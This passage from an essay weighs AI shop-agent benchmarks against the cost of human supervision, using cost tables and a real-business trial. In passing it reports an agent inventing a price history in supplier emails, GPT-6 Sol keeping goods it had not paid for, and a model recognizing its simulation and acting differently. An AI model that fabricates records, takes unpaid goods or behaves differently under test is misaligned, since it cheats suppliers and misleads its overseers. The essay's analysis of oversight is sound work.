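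The test can also make an agent look worse than it is. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th after recognizing the simulation. It remembered from the benchmark's paper that each product had a price sensitivity and a base level of sales. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap. It placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices. It might have been bolder in a real shop, or it might have doubted that the shop was real.

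In December 2026, Andon Labs ran a more realistic check called *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents started 15 real businesses of their own design, mostly small online services. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card, and that the rules allowed no human help. All 15 businesses lost money, and they made 12 sales in total.

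| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending the least. Few new businesses make a profit in three days, and a website has no passers-by, so this result is little evidence about vending. It is still a useful warning against treating a simulated profit as a forecast.

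### Human managers get help too

One objection is that these adjustments hold an AI agent to a standard that no human manager could meet. Under the lower bound, for example, a human manager whose boss approves purchases would also get no credit for the stock.

Human managers also get help with decisions, so only help beyond what an ordinary manager would get should count against the agent. For example, a reminder not to sell a car for $1 should count, but a required signature on a large purchase should not, because that is normal for managers too.

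For profit, the answer is to treat both businesses alike. A human-run shop pays its restocker and bookkeeper, so an AI-run shop should too. But the human-run shop also pays its manager, and the AI-run shop saves most of that salary. With invented weekly figures for an office fridge:

| | Human manager | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | $100 | $80 |
| Restocking, one hour | −$30 | −$30 |
| Manager, two hours | −$60 | None |
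| Supervision, half an hour | None | −$15 |
| Use of the model | None | −$20 |
| Result | $10 | $15 |

Here the agent is worse than the human manager at running the fridge but makes more money. If the agent needed an hour of supervision instead of half an hour, the shop would only break even, and the human manager would make more money. A company could therefore sensibly choose a mediocre AI manager, as long as it knew how much supervision the agent needed.

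Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, tells companies to expect AI to cost 90 percent less than human labor, including setup. He limits this to highly repetitive work, where a company can spread the cost over many uses. That covers reordering crisps, but not deciding what to do about a customer who claims to represent 164,000 Apple employees.

### Cheaper supervision

Another objection is that the discount will soon be out of date. The best score on Vending-Bench 2 has risen by about $822 a month, and Backlund expected companies to stop keeping people in the loop once agents worked a thousand times faster than humans. If supervision soon costs almost nothing, estimating that cost may seem pointless.

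That is a good reason to use a smaller u when forecasting a shop in 2027, but it does not change the 2025 results, which came from that year's models and helpers.

Supervision time also falls more slowly than the number of mistakes, because somebody still has to look for the mistakes that remain. Suppose a person spends ten minutes a day reading an agent's messages and makes 20 three-minute corrections a week, for a total of 130 minutes a week. If a better model needs only two corrections, the total falls to 76 minutes. Corrections have dropped by 90 percent, but the work has dropped by only about 40 percent. AI monitors can take over some of the reading, but when Latent Space asked in 2026 how Andon Labs got through all its logs, Backlund said the company skimmed them, sometimes had models read them, and was probably missing some things.

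The remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot. Anyone reading Slack would notice a Cybertruck priced at $1, but to catch an invented price history, a supervisor would have to compare the agent's email with what the supplier had actually charged. This kind of behavior has not steadily faded, either. Petersson told Latent Space that OpenAI's models behaved well in the simulation and that the worrying trend was in Claude, but by September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol was keeping goods it had not paid for.

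Finally, better agents are likely to get more money to spend. If the chance of a serious mistake falls by 90% while the agent's budget grows from $1,000 to $100,000, the expected loss is ten times as large. A supervisor would then be worth more to the business, even if the agent rarely needed one.
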